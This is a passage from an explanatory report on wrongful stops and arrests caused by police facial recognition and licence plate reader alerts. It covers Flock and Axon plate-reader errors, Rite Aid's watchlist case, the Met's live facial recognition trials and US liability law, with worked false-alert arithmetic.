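The police and the industry reply that the rules were sound and officers broke them. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics* sums up the Post's review as showing that police, not software, arrest people. After Dillon sued, the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs Florida's face search system, said that results are "never 'matches'" and that its training makes this clear. It told ABC News that liability for arresting someone on a search result alone "rests solely with any officer who did so" (*Man sues law enforcement*, 2026). The ACLU's Wessler agrees that the software doesn't produce matches,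 and told CBS News that even the companies that make it say it can produce only possible leads.

The police can also cite cases in which the rules worked. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, federal investigators used face recognition alongside phone location data and social media posts, and the investigation led to more than 1,200 convictions.

The police are right that ordinary detective work would have prevented most of the known wrongful arrests. Trevis Williams, whom New York police arrested in 2025, was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. Michael Oliver, arrested in Detroit in 2019, had tattoos covering both arms. Noticing such differences takes no special training, and the detectives usually had weeks or months to do it. They don't fit Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone very well, because they had far more control over the outcome than someone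 with a few seconds to respond to an alert.

The rules may not have been sound. Jacksonville Beach's policy was much like Orlando's, and didn't specify what the agency's "own identity determination" involves. An officer could reasonably think that a line-up was enough. The policy also didn't require a supervisor to review the warrant application, and it didn't specify what officers should tell the judge about the search. Fargo had no policy on face recognition when its detective sought Lipps's arrest, according to her complaint.

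FindLaw reported that Fargo's former police chief, Dave Zibolski, at first said the charges against Lipps rested on more than the face match. In March 2026 he conceded there were "steps we overlooked" and called the case "a big training issue", but pointed out that the state's attorney's office had also reviewed it, according to Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026). He said that under a new process a supervisor could suggest further steps before a case went to prosecutors. The Fargo Police Department's policy from that month, *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), calls a search result "an investigative lead only", much as Detroit's did in 2019. The city denies all of Lipps's allegations and has asked the judge to dismiss her lawsuit, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million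 suit* (2026).

Wessler's evidence doesn't fully support his claim that warnings don't work, because cases in which an officer heeds a warning and drops a bad lead don't appear in ACLU reports. The cases do show that a warning often fails when it doesn't name the steps an officer must take. Wessler admits that nobody knows whether these failures are caused by automation bias, poor training, pressure to close cases or a lack of consequences for officers.

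Dillon's case suggests that a lack of consequences may be part of it. The Jacksonville Beach police said the decision to go ahead with a warrant was "solely" up to the State Attorney's Office. According to Dillon's complaint, the department did not investigate the arrest, retrain its officers or add the missing safeguards to its policy, and it promoted O'Connell to corporal about six weeks after prosecutors dropped the charges.

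## Licence plate alerts and the errors a visual check can catch

Scott O'Connell had seven months after the face match to find out whether Robert Dillon was the right man. An officer who gets a licence plate alert may have only a few minutes before the car is gone, and he may approach it with his gun drawn. Checking whether two short strings of characters match is easier, though, than judging whether two photographs show the same person. A careful look will catch nearly every misread, but it can't show that a record is out of date or that the car had nothing to do with the crime.

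### From the image to the alert

The software reads a plate character by character and assigns each character a confidence level. In The Drive's *Flock's CEO Finally Faced Me After My Wrongful Stop*, Joel Feder, the car reviewer whom police surrounded in Plymouth, interviewed Flock Safety's chief executive, Garrett Langley. Langley said that if the confidence is 99 per cent for four characters but only 80 per cent for the fifth, Flock stores the image and doesn't send an alert. He would not give the exact threshold.

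Flock's software also records each vehicle's make, colour and body type, along with features such as roof racks and broken lights. Police can search these descriptions when they have no plate number, according to the *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) that the Innocence Project and the Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law filed in support of a legal challenge to the cameras in Norfolk, Virginia.

The software compares each plate with several hot lists. One is the FBI's national crime database, where police forces across the country record stolen cars. Many forces also keep their own lists. Flock requires an expiry date on local entries, according to Langley, but the FBI has no such rule. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General found that the city police department's manual entries expire after three days, while the county sheriff's stay until someone removes them.

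An alert can be wrong because the system misread the plate, matched it to the wrong record or relied on an incorrect record. Police can also draw the wrong conclusion from an alert when the reading, match and record are all correct.

| Error | Example | Does a look at the plate reveal it? | What else would reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread | A 7 read as a 2 | Yes | The car's make and colour |
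| Wrong state | A Colorado plate matched with a Montana one | Yes, if the alert gives the state | The type of vehicle |
| Partial match | 34 10 DTM matched with 34 DTM | It shows a difference, but not what the difference means | The vehicle identification number |
| Stale record | A recovered car still listed as stolen | No | A call to the agency that made the entry |
| Wrong record | A warrant listed under someone else's plate | No | The warrant itself |
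| Correct data misused | A car recorded miles from the crime | No | The time and place of the photograph |

### Why accurate cameras can send mostly wrong alerts

Suppose a camera misreads a share e of the plates that pass it. Most misreads do no harm, because the wrong characters don't match anything on the hot list. Let q be the chance that they do match something, and let w be the share of passing cars that police really want. Then

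share of alerts that are wrong = e·q / (e·q + (1 − e)·w)

If e = 4 per cent, q = 6 in 10,000 and w = 1 in 100,000, then out of a million cars, the camera misreads 40,000, and 24 of those misreads match the hot list. It reads the other 960,000 correctly, and about ten of those cars are wanted. So about 24 of 34 alerts, or 71 per cent, are wrong, although the camera reads 96 per cent of plates correctly.

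This happens because wanted cars are so rare. Face searches have the same problem when the culprit is seldom in the gallery. With the same q and w, the share of wrong alerts changes with the camera's accuracy as follows.

| Plates read correctly | Alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 90% | 87% |
| 93% | 82% |
| 96% | 71% |
| 99% | 38% |
| 99.9% | 6% |

The value of q depends partly on the length of the hot list. If the list contains 60,000 of 100 million possible plates, a random misread has a 6 in 10,000 chance of matching one of them, and doubling the list doubles that chance. Matching on only part of a plate also raises q, while comparing the state or the make of the car lowers it.

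### Flock's accuracy claims

Flock's figures for its own accuracy vary. The company claims its cameras accurately capture 93 of every 100 plates that pass them, according to the Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (2026). Feder cited a figure of 99 per cent to Langley and said it was all over the company's website. In September 2025 a Flock representative told the city council of Coralville, Iowa, that plate recognition was "about 90%", according to the Innocence Project and the Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law. These figures may not measure the same thing. A plate the camera misses altogether lowers the share of plates captured but can't set off a false alert.

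Flock's cameras make about 20 billion reads a month, so even a 1 per cent error rate would mean 200 million misreads. When Feder raised this, Langley replied, rightly, that the number to worry about was the rate of false alerts. If q, the share of misreads that trigger an alert, were 6 in 10,000, those 200 million misreads would produce about 120,000 false alerts a month, which is still a lot.

The confidence threshold should reduce false alerts further. Suppose it held back nine misreads in ten, along with one correct read in ten. In the example of a million cars, false alerts would fall from 24 to about two and correct ones from ten to nine, so only about 22 per cent of alerts would be wrong. But police would miss some of the cars they want.

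Langley also told Feder that officers question fewer than one alert in a million. Roseville alone had 1,011 misreads, which would be fewer than one in a million only if Flock had sent more than a billion alerts. He may have been counting only doubts that officers record in the app, or only alerts more recent than Roseville's, which are from 2023 and 2024.

An independent test would help settle this. IPVM, a company that tests security cameras, says it repeatedly offered over two years to pay full price for Flock's products, and that Flock blocked it from buying any. The Innocence Project's brief cites a 2021 IPVM test as showing a 10 per cent error rate. But according to Gadget Review's *The $7.5 Billion Death Trap*, that was roughly how often the cameras got the state wrong, not how often they misread the plate number.

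### How Roseville caught its misreads

In Roseville, a dispatcher checks the photograph and the record, and an officer then reads the physical plate back to the dispatcher. Finally, the police department must confirm that the vehicle is still linked to an active criminal violation before officers stop it.

The department reported no stops from 1,011 misreads, but the procedure's true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 340. If each misread has a chance p of leading to a stop, the chance of seeing no stops is (1 − p)^1,011, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.3 per cent. At that rate, 120,000 false alerts a month would lead to about 350 wrongful stops a month.

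Even this calculation is slightly generous, because it treats each misread as a separate test. The software repeatedly confused an 8 with a 9 on one resident's plate, and officers learned to ignore the alerts, according to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town*. If that resident's car is stolen, officers may ignore a genuine alert. Some of the other misreads may have had no consequences because officers never found the car.

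Still, the result is impressive, and the procedure helps explain it. The first person to check is at a desk rather than driving. The officer then looks at the plate itself, so dirt or glare in the photograph needn't mislead him, and reading the number aloud makes him pay attention to each character.

The high error rate may also have helped staff catch mistakes. In the face-matching experiments, people missed more mismatches when mismatches were rare, but in Roseville seven alerts in ten were wrong, so staff had reason to expect errors. If Flock improved its cameras until only one alert in 100 was a misread, officers would have far fewer errors to catch but might miss a larger share of them.

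Flock attributes the high error rate to an unusual installation. The city had asked for cameras that photographed only the backs of vehicles, and they were older models, mounted higher and further from the traffic than the company recommends, so Roseville is a poor guide to Flock's cameras elsewhere. But the company knew about the errors. In emails described by Carscoops, supervisors complained of "blatant misreads" and a Flock product manager replied that he was "writing code as we speak".

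### What happened in Los Angeles

An alert can also be wrong when the plate matches. In August and September 2025, Los Angeles police officers confirmed 161 alerts as accurate plate matches, but further investigation showed that the cars were not stolen. Over the same period, alerts led them to 337 stolen vehicles.

These alerts came from Axon's cameras inside police cars, not from Flock's cameras on poles. The two systems are easy to confuse because the department let its agreement with Flock lapse soon after the inspector general published the figures, and 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* linked the two events.

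The real error rate is unknown. The Axon system flagged 5,911 different plates in those two months, and for most of them the only recorded outcome is the software's default, "no action taken", so nobody knows how many of those cars were stolen. Dividing 161 by the total of 161 and 337 gives 32 per cent, while dividing it by all the flagged plates gives less than 3 per cent.

Another 1,182 entries were unreliable, often because several officers had recorded different outcomes for the same incident. The inspector general's categories also overlap, since they add up to more than the total of 5,911.

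404 Media wrote that police had "pulled over" 161 innocent people, but the inspector general did not go that far. Some of the cars may have been parked, or an officer may have found the mistake on his computer before stopping anyone. Stops could carry serious risk, since 46 of the 68 that led to arrests were high-risk stops, in which officers typically call for backup and order people out of the car at gunpoint.

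Visually checking the plate could not have caught any of the 161 errors, because the plates matched. The department blamed the errors mainly on other agencies and owners who were slow to clear their entries. Its policy tells officers to "attempt to verify" a record before a stop, which is weaker than Roseville's requirement that a dispatcher contact the agency that entered the record.

Roseville's rule would take much more work in Los Angeles. Roseville averaged about two alerts a day, while the Los Angeles in-car cameras alone flagged almost 100 different plates a day. According to Guessing Headlights' *Oakland Police Swamped by Over One Million Camera Alerts*, police in Oakland received so many alerts that they switched off notifications for stolen vehicles. A force that can't check its alerts may be wise to turn them off, but it loses one of the main benefits of the cameras.

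### When officers get the plate check wrong

On 11 April 2024, a Flock camera in Toledo, Ohio, misread a 7 as a 2 on the licence plate of Brandon Upchurch's red Dodge pickup and matched it with a stolen tan Chevrolet Malibu. Officer Adrian Wilson pointed his gun at Upchurch without checking the plate, according to the complaint quoted in Atlanta Black Star's *'What Is All You Doing, Man?'*. Wilson then called for backup and read the correct number to the dispatcher. By then he knew it was the wrong vehicle, the complaint says, but he carried on because of how Upchurch was behaving. He didn't tell the other officers about the mismatch.

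A police dog bit Upchurch as he was getting down on the ground. Because of his injuries, he lost his job as a forklift driver and then his home, according to the Innocence Project's brief. Prosecutors charged him with offences that arose only from the stop, and a court dismissed the charges four months later. The department verbally reprimanded Wilson for "failing to verify the plate as stolen".

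The check in Toledo revealed the error only after Wilson had drawn his gun. By that point, an innocent driver's fear or confusion can look suspicious, so a check is much more useful before the stop than after it has begun.

Flock could also have made the error more obvious. Its software records the make, colour and type of each vehicle, so it could compare these with the stolen car's description and warn the officer of any mismatch. It shouldn't suppress mismatched alerts, because thieves often swap plates. Los Angeles police found 24 stolen plates on cars that nobody had reported stolen.

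In Sherwood, Arkansas, the officer did check before he stopped the SUV. He wrote in his report that he had looked at the plate reader's picture and "observed it as Arkansas APX55Y", but the plate was APX55X, according to Carscoops. He said a broken plate frame had obscured it. He also already knew what the software had read, and the face-matching experiments suggest that this makes people quicker to accept a match. Looking at the same picture as the software isn't an independent check, because whatever obscured the plate is still in the picture.

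The picture can be even less useful at night. Late one night in 2009, a plate reader on a San Francisco police car misread a 3 as a 7 on Denise Green's plate, and the photograph was too blurry to read. Several officers surrounded her at gunpoint, and none of them checked the plate itself until about 20 minutes later.

In Gunnison, Colorado, an officer stopped a mother and two teenagers even though dispatch had reportedly cleared their car twice. A third confirmation would hardly have helped; the officer needed a rule against stopping a car once dispatch had cleared it. The department later apologised and stopped responding to Flock alerts, according to Focal News.

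Sometimes an alert contains more than one error. In Morristown, Tennessee, a Flock camera misread an O as a zero, and police held two grandparents at gunpoint while their three-year-old granddaughter watched from the car. According to the Innocence Project's brief, the stolen vehicle police thought they had found had already been located. Looking at the plate or calling about the record could have prevented the stop.

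### The "34 DTM" cars

The Plymouth stop began when a plate belonging to Jaguar Land Rover went missing during a photo shoot in Los Angeles. The plate number was 34 03 DTM, with the 03 much smaller than the rest. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department entered it in the national database as 34 DTM and listed it as stolen instead of lost.

The company lends cars to journalists, many with plates in the same series. Police in Plymouth tracked Feder's Range Rover for days before four police cars boxed him and his wife in outside a shop. As Feder wrote in *How Flock Cameras Wrongly Tracked Me for Days Over 'Stolen' Plates*, an officer then showed him the alert's photograph, in which the plate clearly read 34 10 DTM. The officer said police were tracking four other cars in Minnesota that week for the same reason.

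Police next stopped Tim Esterdahl, another motoring journalist, who was driving a Range Rover with the plate 34 08 DTM. He had read Feder's story and could explain the mistake, but the officer couldn't find the car's identification number in his computer because the company had never sold the car. The stop took 90 minutes, according to Pickup Truck Talk's *Flock Camera AI Screw-Up Led to My 90-Minute Police Traffic Stop* (2026).

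Flock's chief communications officer, Joshua Thomas, argued that the software had done what police asked. "It was asked, can you find this? And it did find that," he said, as quoted in Jalopnik's *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops Just A Result Of Flock Cameras*. He also said Flock would have sent the alert even if all the digits had been the same size, according to Schneier's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*. Thomas said that police want alerts for partial matches and that Flock trains officers to compare the plate with the entry.

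Partial matches are useful because a witness to a hit-and-run may remember only a few characters, and police would rather check several cars than miss the right one. But an entry with two digits missing can match 100 different plates, and at most one of them is the plate police want. An officer who knows that a match is partial will treat the alert as one possibility among many. According to Jalopnik, the alerts the officers received didn't show whether a match was full or partial.

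Thomas's advice to compare the plates wouldn't have been enough in Plymouth. Anyone comparing them would have noticed an extra 10, but might not have known whether it mattered on an unfamiliar kind of New Jersey plate. Flock could easily have labelled the alert as a partial match so that the officers knew what to look for.

Langley put most of the blame on the national database, because police who find a bad entry can't remove it themselves. Flock lets an agency suppress alerts for a particular entry, but only within its own area. If Plymouth suppressed them, Feder could still set off alerts in Minneapolis. Langley suggested that when one agency disputes an entry, the agency that made it should have a day or a week to defend it before it is removed.

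### Records that keep causing stops

Amber Newell was driving near Milwaukee on 6 August 2026 when a Flock camera flagged her car in connection with a homicide. Officers stopped her at gunpoint, and it happened again within a week. Milwaukee police said an employee should have deleted the alert days earlier, according to Fstoppers' *A Flock Camera Flagged Her Car in a Homicide by Mistake*. FOX 13 News Utah's *Woman hires attorney after Flock camera database error leads to gunpoint stop* (2026) reported that she lost two jobs because of the error.

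A bad record can trigger an alert every time the car passes a camera, while a misread usually triggers only one. Police kept stopping Colorado driver Kyle Dausman over another man's warrant because a clerk had confused his truck's plate with a similar one, as Landes explained in *Database Error Leaves Colorado Driver Facing Repeated Police Stops*. According to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras Are Going To Get Drivers Killed*, the state patrol said that only Gilpin County, which had issued the warrant, could correct the entry. Each officer could discover the mistake and let him go, but the next officer would get the same alert.

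In 2018, a correct plate reading led police to stop Brian Hofer and hold him and his brother at gunpoint. Their rental car had been recovered earlier that year but was still on the stolen list. Hofer, who now runs a privacy group, says in CBS News' *When license plate readers get it wrong* that officers should check each match by hand, but that this isn't enough because the plate may match an incorrect entry.

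Police in Jackson Township, Ohio, detained Michael Smith over a missing child whom Cleveland police had already found at a hospital. Cleveland police had closed the case without removing Smith's plate from the hot list. Checking the list would have shown the same outdated entry, but a phone call to the investigators would probably have cleared him.

### When the camera data point the other way

In November 2025, police in San Diego were looking for a red Alfa Romeo after an attempted carjacking. They had no plate number, so they searched Flock's records for cars that fitted the description. They found one and arrested Hugo Parra, who had been riding in it. The suspect had worn a grey hoodie, but Parra's was white, according to Ars Technica's *Man jailed for a month* (2026).

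*When Flock Cameras Become Judge and Jury* (2026), by the campaign group Ban the Cams, reports that the camera recorded Parra's car five miles from the crime scene 23 seconds after the crime. The car would have had to travel at nearly 800 miles an hour to get there. Ars Technica reported that police also relied on a witness, but the car still could not have made that journey in the time. Parra spent almost a month in jail.

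A search by description works more like a face search than like a hot-list alert. The software returns cars that look like the one police want, so a visual check does little to show whether a car is the right one. The time and location of the photograph are much better evidence, and in Parra's case police already had both.

Detroit police made a similar mistake in 2023 after witnesses to a shooting described a Dodge Charger. They searched for Chargers in the area and found Isoke Robinson's, which a camera had recorded two miles from the scene. The car in the shooting had no fog lights, but hers did, so a proper visual check of the car, not just its plate, would have helped. Officers handcuffed her and kept her car for three weeks.

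Even when a car was near the crime, its driver may be innocent. In September 2025, an officer in Columbine Valley, Colorado, accused Chrisanna Elser of stealing a package after Flock cameras recorded her truck in town. "Nothing gets in or out of the town without us knowing about it," he told her, according to 404 Media's *Cop Used Flock to Wrongfully Accuse a Woman*. She had gone there to see her tailor. She offered to show him video from her dashboard camera, but he refused to watch it. Police dropped the case only after she had spent days collecting evidence.

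The car's owner may also be the wrong person. In Redmond, Washington, police handcuffed a man in his driveway after Flock data linked his car to his son's warrant, according to Gadget Review's *When Flock Cameras Become Judge and Jury*.

### Counting the known mistakes

In a July 2026 analysis of media reports and court records, the Institute for Justice found at least 27 cases of wrongful stops and similar errors since 2018. Its list has since grown to 37. In nearly two-thirds of the 27, officers realised their mistake only after pointing guns at innocent people. Machine errors accounted for about a third of the mistakes. In the rest, people had entered the wrong information or misunderstood the data.

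The institute's list covers only fixed cameras, so it leaves out readers on police cars, including those behind the 161 errors in Los Angeles. The list also includes a single entry for Roseville's misreads, so not every entry is a stop. The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) is a separate, broader collection of 197 incidents, many involving officers who used the cameras to stalk people or for other private purposes. Those incidents would add little to an assessment of how well officers check alerts.

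The four longest jail stays on the list of errors lasted between 12 and 30 days. In all four cases, police had wrongly connected a car or its driver with an earlier crime, and no misread plate appears in any of the entries. Misreads can be very dangerous during the stop but are usually easy to clear up afterwards. Someone wrongly linked to a crime through a correctly read plate may have to prove that he was somewhere else.

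Misreads probably make up a larger share of false alerts than of known wrongful stops. In Roseville, they accounted for 71 per cent of the alerts but led to no stops. If officers elsewhere catch a good part of their misreads, the remaining wrongful stops will mostly involve bad records and bad inferences, which officers could not have caught by looking at the plate.

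## Live face alerts in shops and streets

A live face alert gives staff as little time as a plate alert, but they have no plate number to check. They have to compare two photographs and decide whether to stop a person who is already walking away.

A live camera scans mostly people who have done nothing, whereas a detective's search starts with a crime and a picture of someone who may have committed it. A false match on a live camera can therefore lead staff to stop any shopper.

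### Distance and time

In police deployments, an operator in a van or control room usually compares the two pictures, then radios a description to officers further along the street, who stop the person and ask for identification.

The time the operator has to check a match depends on how far those officers stand from the camera. People walk at about 1.4 metres a second, so officers ten metres away give the operator about seven seconds. At 50 metres the operator has about 36 seconds, but by then the person may have disappeared into a crowd. In Hua and colleagues' face-matching experiment, people relied more on the software when they had less time to look.

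In a shop, the same employee may receive the alert, compare the pictures and confront the customer.

### Rite Aid

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used live face matching in hundreds of its shops between 2012 and 2020 without telling customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sued the company in December 2023. Rite Aid settled, so the allegations in the complaint (FTC, 2023) never went to trial. Rite Aid said it disagreed with the allegations about face recognition, as Zboraj reported in Progressive Grocer.

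According to the complaint, Rite Aid built a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of people, most of whom it suspected of shoplifting or other wrongdoing in its shops. It trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible". Staff added stills from security cameras, pictures taken on phones and photographs of driving licences, and the company generally kept these images indefinitely. One vendor warned that an entry without a good photograph was not useful. Rite Aid had written rules on picture quality but often broke them.

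When Rite Aid's software matched a customer with someone on the list, it sent both pictures to an employee's phone with an instruction. The most common instruction was "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the customer to leave and calling the police if he refused. Rite Aid told employees to follow the instruction if they believed the match was right.

They had little basis for that belief. The alerts generally left out the similarity score. Rite Aid's policy called for one or two hours of training, but the company rarely had a record that employees had received it. The training covered how to use the app and add people to the watchlist, but not how to compare two faces. Employees were also supposed to call out the name on the watchlist before asking a customer to leave, but most entries had no name.

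Over five days, one picture set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops, including hundreds each in New York and Los Angeles. Employees asked some of the flagged customers to leave. The average shop received only about seven of these alerts, so an employee looking at his phone could not have seen that the same picture was setting off alerts in so many other shops.

In the eight months to July 2020, Rite Aid's face recognition system produced more than 2,000 alerts that came so soon after another alert for the same picture, in a distant place, that one person could hardly have caused both. Rite Aid or its vendor could easily have spotted these alerts, and software could have held them back without anyone comparing faces.

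Employees recorded thousands of false alerts in those eight months, but sometimes they noticed the error too late. The software once matched a Black woman with a picture that employees described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair". They called the police and asked her to leave before they realised the mistake. In another shop, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

Employees also went beyond their instructions. When told only to observe a customer or provide service, they more often recorded asking the customer to leave than observing him.

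Rite Aid learned little from its errors. The first vendor's system had no way to record what happened after an alert. The second vendor's system did, but employees left about two-thirds of alerts without an outcome, against company policy. In May 2020, staff in the Bronx added a picture to the watchlist. By July it had set off over 1,000 alerts, more than 99 per cent of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3 per cent of these alerts, and it was always "Bad Match", but the picture stayed on the watchlist.

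The first vendor's contract disclaimed responsibility for any "false identification or misidentification". The second vendor's alerts labelled each match "PROBABLE" and added that "Discretion is advised", but this gave little help to anyone who had never learned how to compare faces. The FTC sued Rite Aid and a subsidiary, but neither vendor. It faulted Rite Aid for never asking the vendors how accurate their software was.

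Rite Aid agreed in the settlement not to use face recognition for security or surveillance for five years, according to the FTC. It also agreed to delete the pictures and any algorithms it developed from them. If it uses a similar system again, it must test the system, train its staff and tell people when it adds them to a watchlist.

### What officers did in London

The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, let independent researchers watch its officers check live alerts. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) describes six trials between June 2018 and February 2019. The software produced 42 alerts, excluding duplicates and alerts from before officers were in position.

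Officers rejected 16 of the 42 alerts, or 38 per cent, and tried to stop the other 26 people. They lost four in the crowd and stopped 22, of whom 14, or 64 per cent, were the wrong person. Even if all 16 rejections were right, officers caught only 16 of the 30 false alerts.

At the first two trials, operators accepted all five alerts, all of which were wrong. Senior officers had told them that an alert was never proof of identity, but at one briefing an officer called the technology "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system". Operators rejected their first alert midway through the third trial, because the woman on the watchlist was much older than the person on camera. After that they grew more confident and rejected 16 of the last 37 alerts. Some of these rejections were easy, such as when the alert matched people of different sexes.

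Fussey and Murray describe a "presumption to intervene". At the last trial, the practice was to stop the person if the operators disagreed about a match. Operators sometimes radioed a description before deciding on a match, to avoid losing the person. Officers tried to stop the person each time, even when the operators went on to reject the match.

At the last two trials, officers on the street also received the alerts directly on their phones. The Met intended this as a second check, but street officers never rejected a match that the operators had accepted, and they often acted on alerts that the operators had rejected or were still considering. Suppose an operator and a street officer would each accept 40 per cent of false alerts, independently of each other. They will stop 16 per cent of the people wrongly matched if both have to agree, but 64 per cent if either can start a stop alone.

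In one of these stops, five plainclothes officers surrounded a 14-year-old boy in school uniform and led him by the wrists to a side street. The operators rejected the match only after the officers had stopped him.

Lack of time also led to mistakes. When an operator's radio and tablets failed in Soho, he left the van, chased a man on foot and stopped the wrong person. A later, unhurried review found important differences between the two pictures the system had matched. At another trial, the system produced one alert in ten hours, and the operators, bored until then, sent officers after the wrong person.

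More time wouldn't always have led to a better decision. In Soho, operators were starting to reject a match because of an apparent age difference when a colleague, who had already left the van, stopped the man and found that he was wanted. At the last trial, street officers arrested a wanted person whose match the operators had rejected. Some of the 16 people whose matches the operators rejected may have been wanted too.

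The operators also could not tell from the pictures whether the watchlist was up to date. The Met compiled the Soho list nearly two weeks in advance. At a later trial of the software, officers stopped a 15-year-old boy whom it had matched correctly, but the courts or police had already dealt with his case. He set off another alert when he walked past again that afternoon.

### What a higher threshold would have done

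The Met set its match threshold at 0.55 in these trials. It now uses at least 0.6 and typically 0.64, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. Fussey and Murray give the score for each of the 37 alerts at the last four trials, so readers can work out which ones a higher threshold would have removed.

| Match threshold | Alerts | Rejected by officers | Lost in the crowd | Wrong person stopped | Right person stopped |
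|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (used) | 37 | 16 | 4 | 9 | 8 |
| 0.60 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.64 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

At 0.60, the share of stops that were wrong would have fallen from 53 per cent to 14 per cent, but officers would have missed two of the eight people they correctly stopped. At 0.64, they would have stopped nobody by mistake but missed five of the eight. The share of alerts that officers rejected would also have fallen, from 43 per cent to 22 per cent at 0.60 and zero at 0.64. A low rejection rate can therefore mean either that officers accept too many alerts or that the software produces few false ones.

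Raising the threshold to 0.60 would have prevented eight of the nine wrongful stops. In all nine, at least one officer had failed to reject the false match. These numbers are very small, though, and a score of 0.64 may mean something different in the software the Met uses today.

### The Met's figures since then

Live face recognition in London now makes far fewer errors. Between September 2024 and September 2025, the Met scanned more than three million faces and made 962 arrests (Metropolitan Police, *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer*, 2025). The system produced 2,077 alerts (Jacques, *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*, 2025), and the Met counted ten of them as false. Officers spoke to six of the people wrongly matched for less than five minutes each, did not stop the other four, and arrested none of them.

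About one alert in 200 was false, compared with at least one in three during the trials. Officers arrested 962 people and stopped six by mistake. They must have stopped others as well, so probably less than 0.6 per cent of the stops were wrong.

Most of the improvement must have come before any officer saw an alert, from better software, better pictures or a higher threshold. The Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, stresses that trained officers review every alert before anyone acts. Officers avoided stopping four of the ten people wrongly matched, which is no better than in the trials, where they rejected up to 16 of 30 false alerts. Ten cases are too few to show whether officers have become better or worse at this, and some of the four may have got away before officers could stop them.

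Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* quotes the Met as saying that the sample was very small and that no demographic imbalance was statistically significant. Whether the imbalance was significant depends on what proportion of the people who walked past the cameras were Black. If half were Black, eight or more of ten false alerts would involve Black people by chance about 5 per cent of the time. If three in ten were Black, this would happen less than once in 500 times. The Met also says the National Physical Laboratory found the system balanced between ethnic groups at the thresholds it uses.

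A correct match doesn't always lead to an arrest. At the first four deployments listed in the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), the cameras scanned about 61,000 faces against a watchlist of roughly 16,800 people and produced 33 alerts, none of which the Met counted as false. Officers made 15 arrests and took no action in 14 cases. Some of those 14 people may have been on the list only so that officers could check they were obeying a court order. Others may have been there because of outdated records, and the Met's false alert rate would not include alerts caused by that kind of error.

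Operators get little practice at checking matches in places where wanted people seldom pass. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that the British Transport Police spent £320,000 on a trial that scanned more than 500,000 faces and led directly to no arrests. The only reported error was one false match.

The Met is now moving some operators away from the street. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, it mounted cameras on lampposts and similar structures, and staff monitored them remotely while officers waited nearby. Over 470,000 people passed the cameras, and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The Met plans to use the same arrangement in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. A remote operator can't chase someone before his colleagues have decided, which may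 prevent some mistakes. But he will depend entirely on his equipment to describe people in some of London's busiest streets. During the trials, one operator near Leicester Square had to describe a man from his face alone, because the camera had not captured his clothes, and officers never found him.

Standards also vary between police forces. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that the UK's data protection regulator audited five forces and called for better oversight and staff training, though it found more problems with searches of stored images than with live use.

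### Shaun Thompson

On 23 February 2024, a live facial recognition camera near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, who volunteers with young people affected by violence, with a picture of his brother. Officers stopped and questioned him and asked him to prove who he was. When he declined to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him, according to *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (High Court of Justice, 2026).

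Police stopped Thompson while looking for his brother. Information Rights and Wrongs' *JR of Met's Live Facial Recognition Policy dismissed* explains that the brother was on bail, suspected of inflicting grievous bodily harm on Thompson.

Brothers can look so alike that neither a higher threshold nor a careful operator would reliably tell them apart. Once the officers had accepted the match, Thompson had to show that they were wrong. The Met's record of making no arrests after false alerts therefore depends partly on whether the people it stops agree to identify themselves. In the earlier trials, too, officers could arrest people who refused to give fingerprints and take them to a police station to check their identity.

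Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, asked the High Court to rule the Met's policy unlawful. They argued that it left officers too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to look for. On 21 April 2026 the court dismissed the claim. It found that the Met had not breached either claimant's rights and that its policy set clear enough limits, unlike the South Wales Police policy that the Court of Appeal had criticised in an earlier case.

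The judges said they were not concerned with the merits of the technology. The claim covered only the policy the Met adopted in September 2024, almost seven months after officers stopped Thompson. The court therefore did not have to decide whether the officers had checked the match properly. Big Brother Watch is raising money for an appeal.

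## Who is held liable when the check fails

American courts face the question of whether officers checked a match properly, because people whom police wrongly stop or arrest can sue for damages. The High Court did not have to decide that question about the officers who stopped Shaun Thompson. Nearly all of the American suits name an officer, a city or both, and very few name the company that made the software, even though officers have an immunity that companies generally lack.

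### When an officer is liable

Most suits rely on section 1983, a federal law that lets people sue state and local officials for violating their constitutional rights. To win a false arrest claim, the plaintiff must show that the officer lacked probable cause, meaning enough evidence for a reasonable person to believe that the suspect had committed a crime. Stopping a car requires only reasonable suspicion based on specific facts. An officer can meet either standard and still be wrong, so an innocent person may spend a night in jail without anyone having broken the law.

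Even an officer who broke the law may have qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated a right that was clearly established at the time. Plaintiffs usually need an earlier ruling on similar facts, which the first people harmed by a new technology are unlikely to have.

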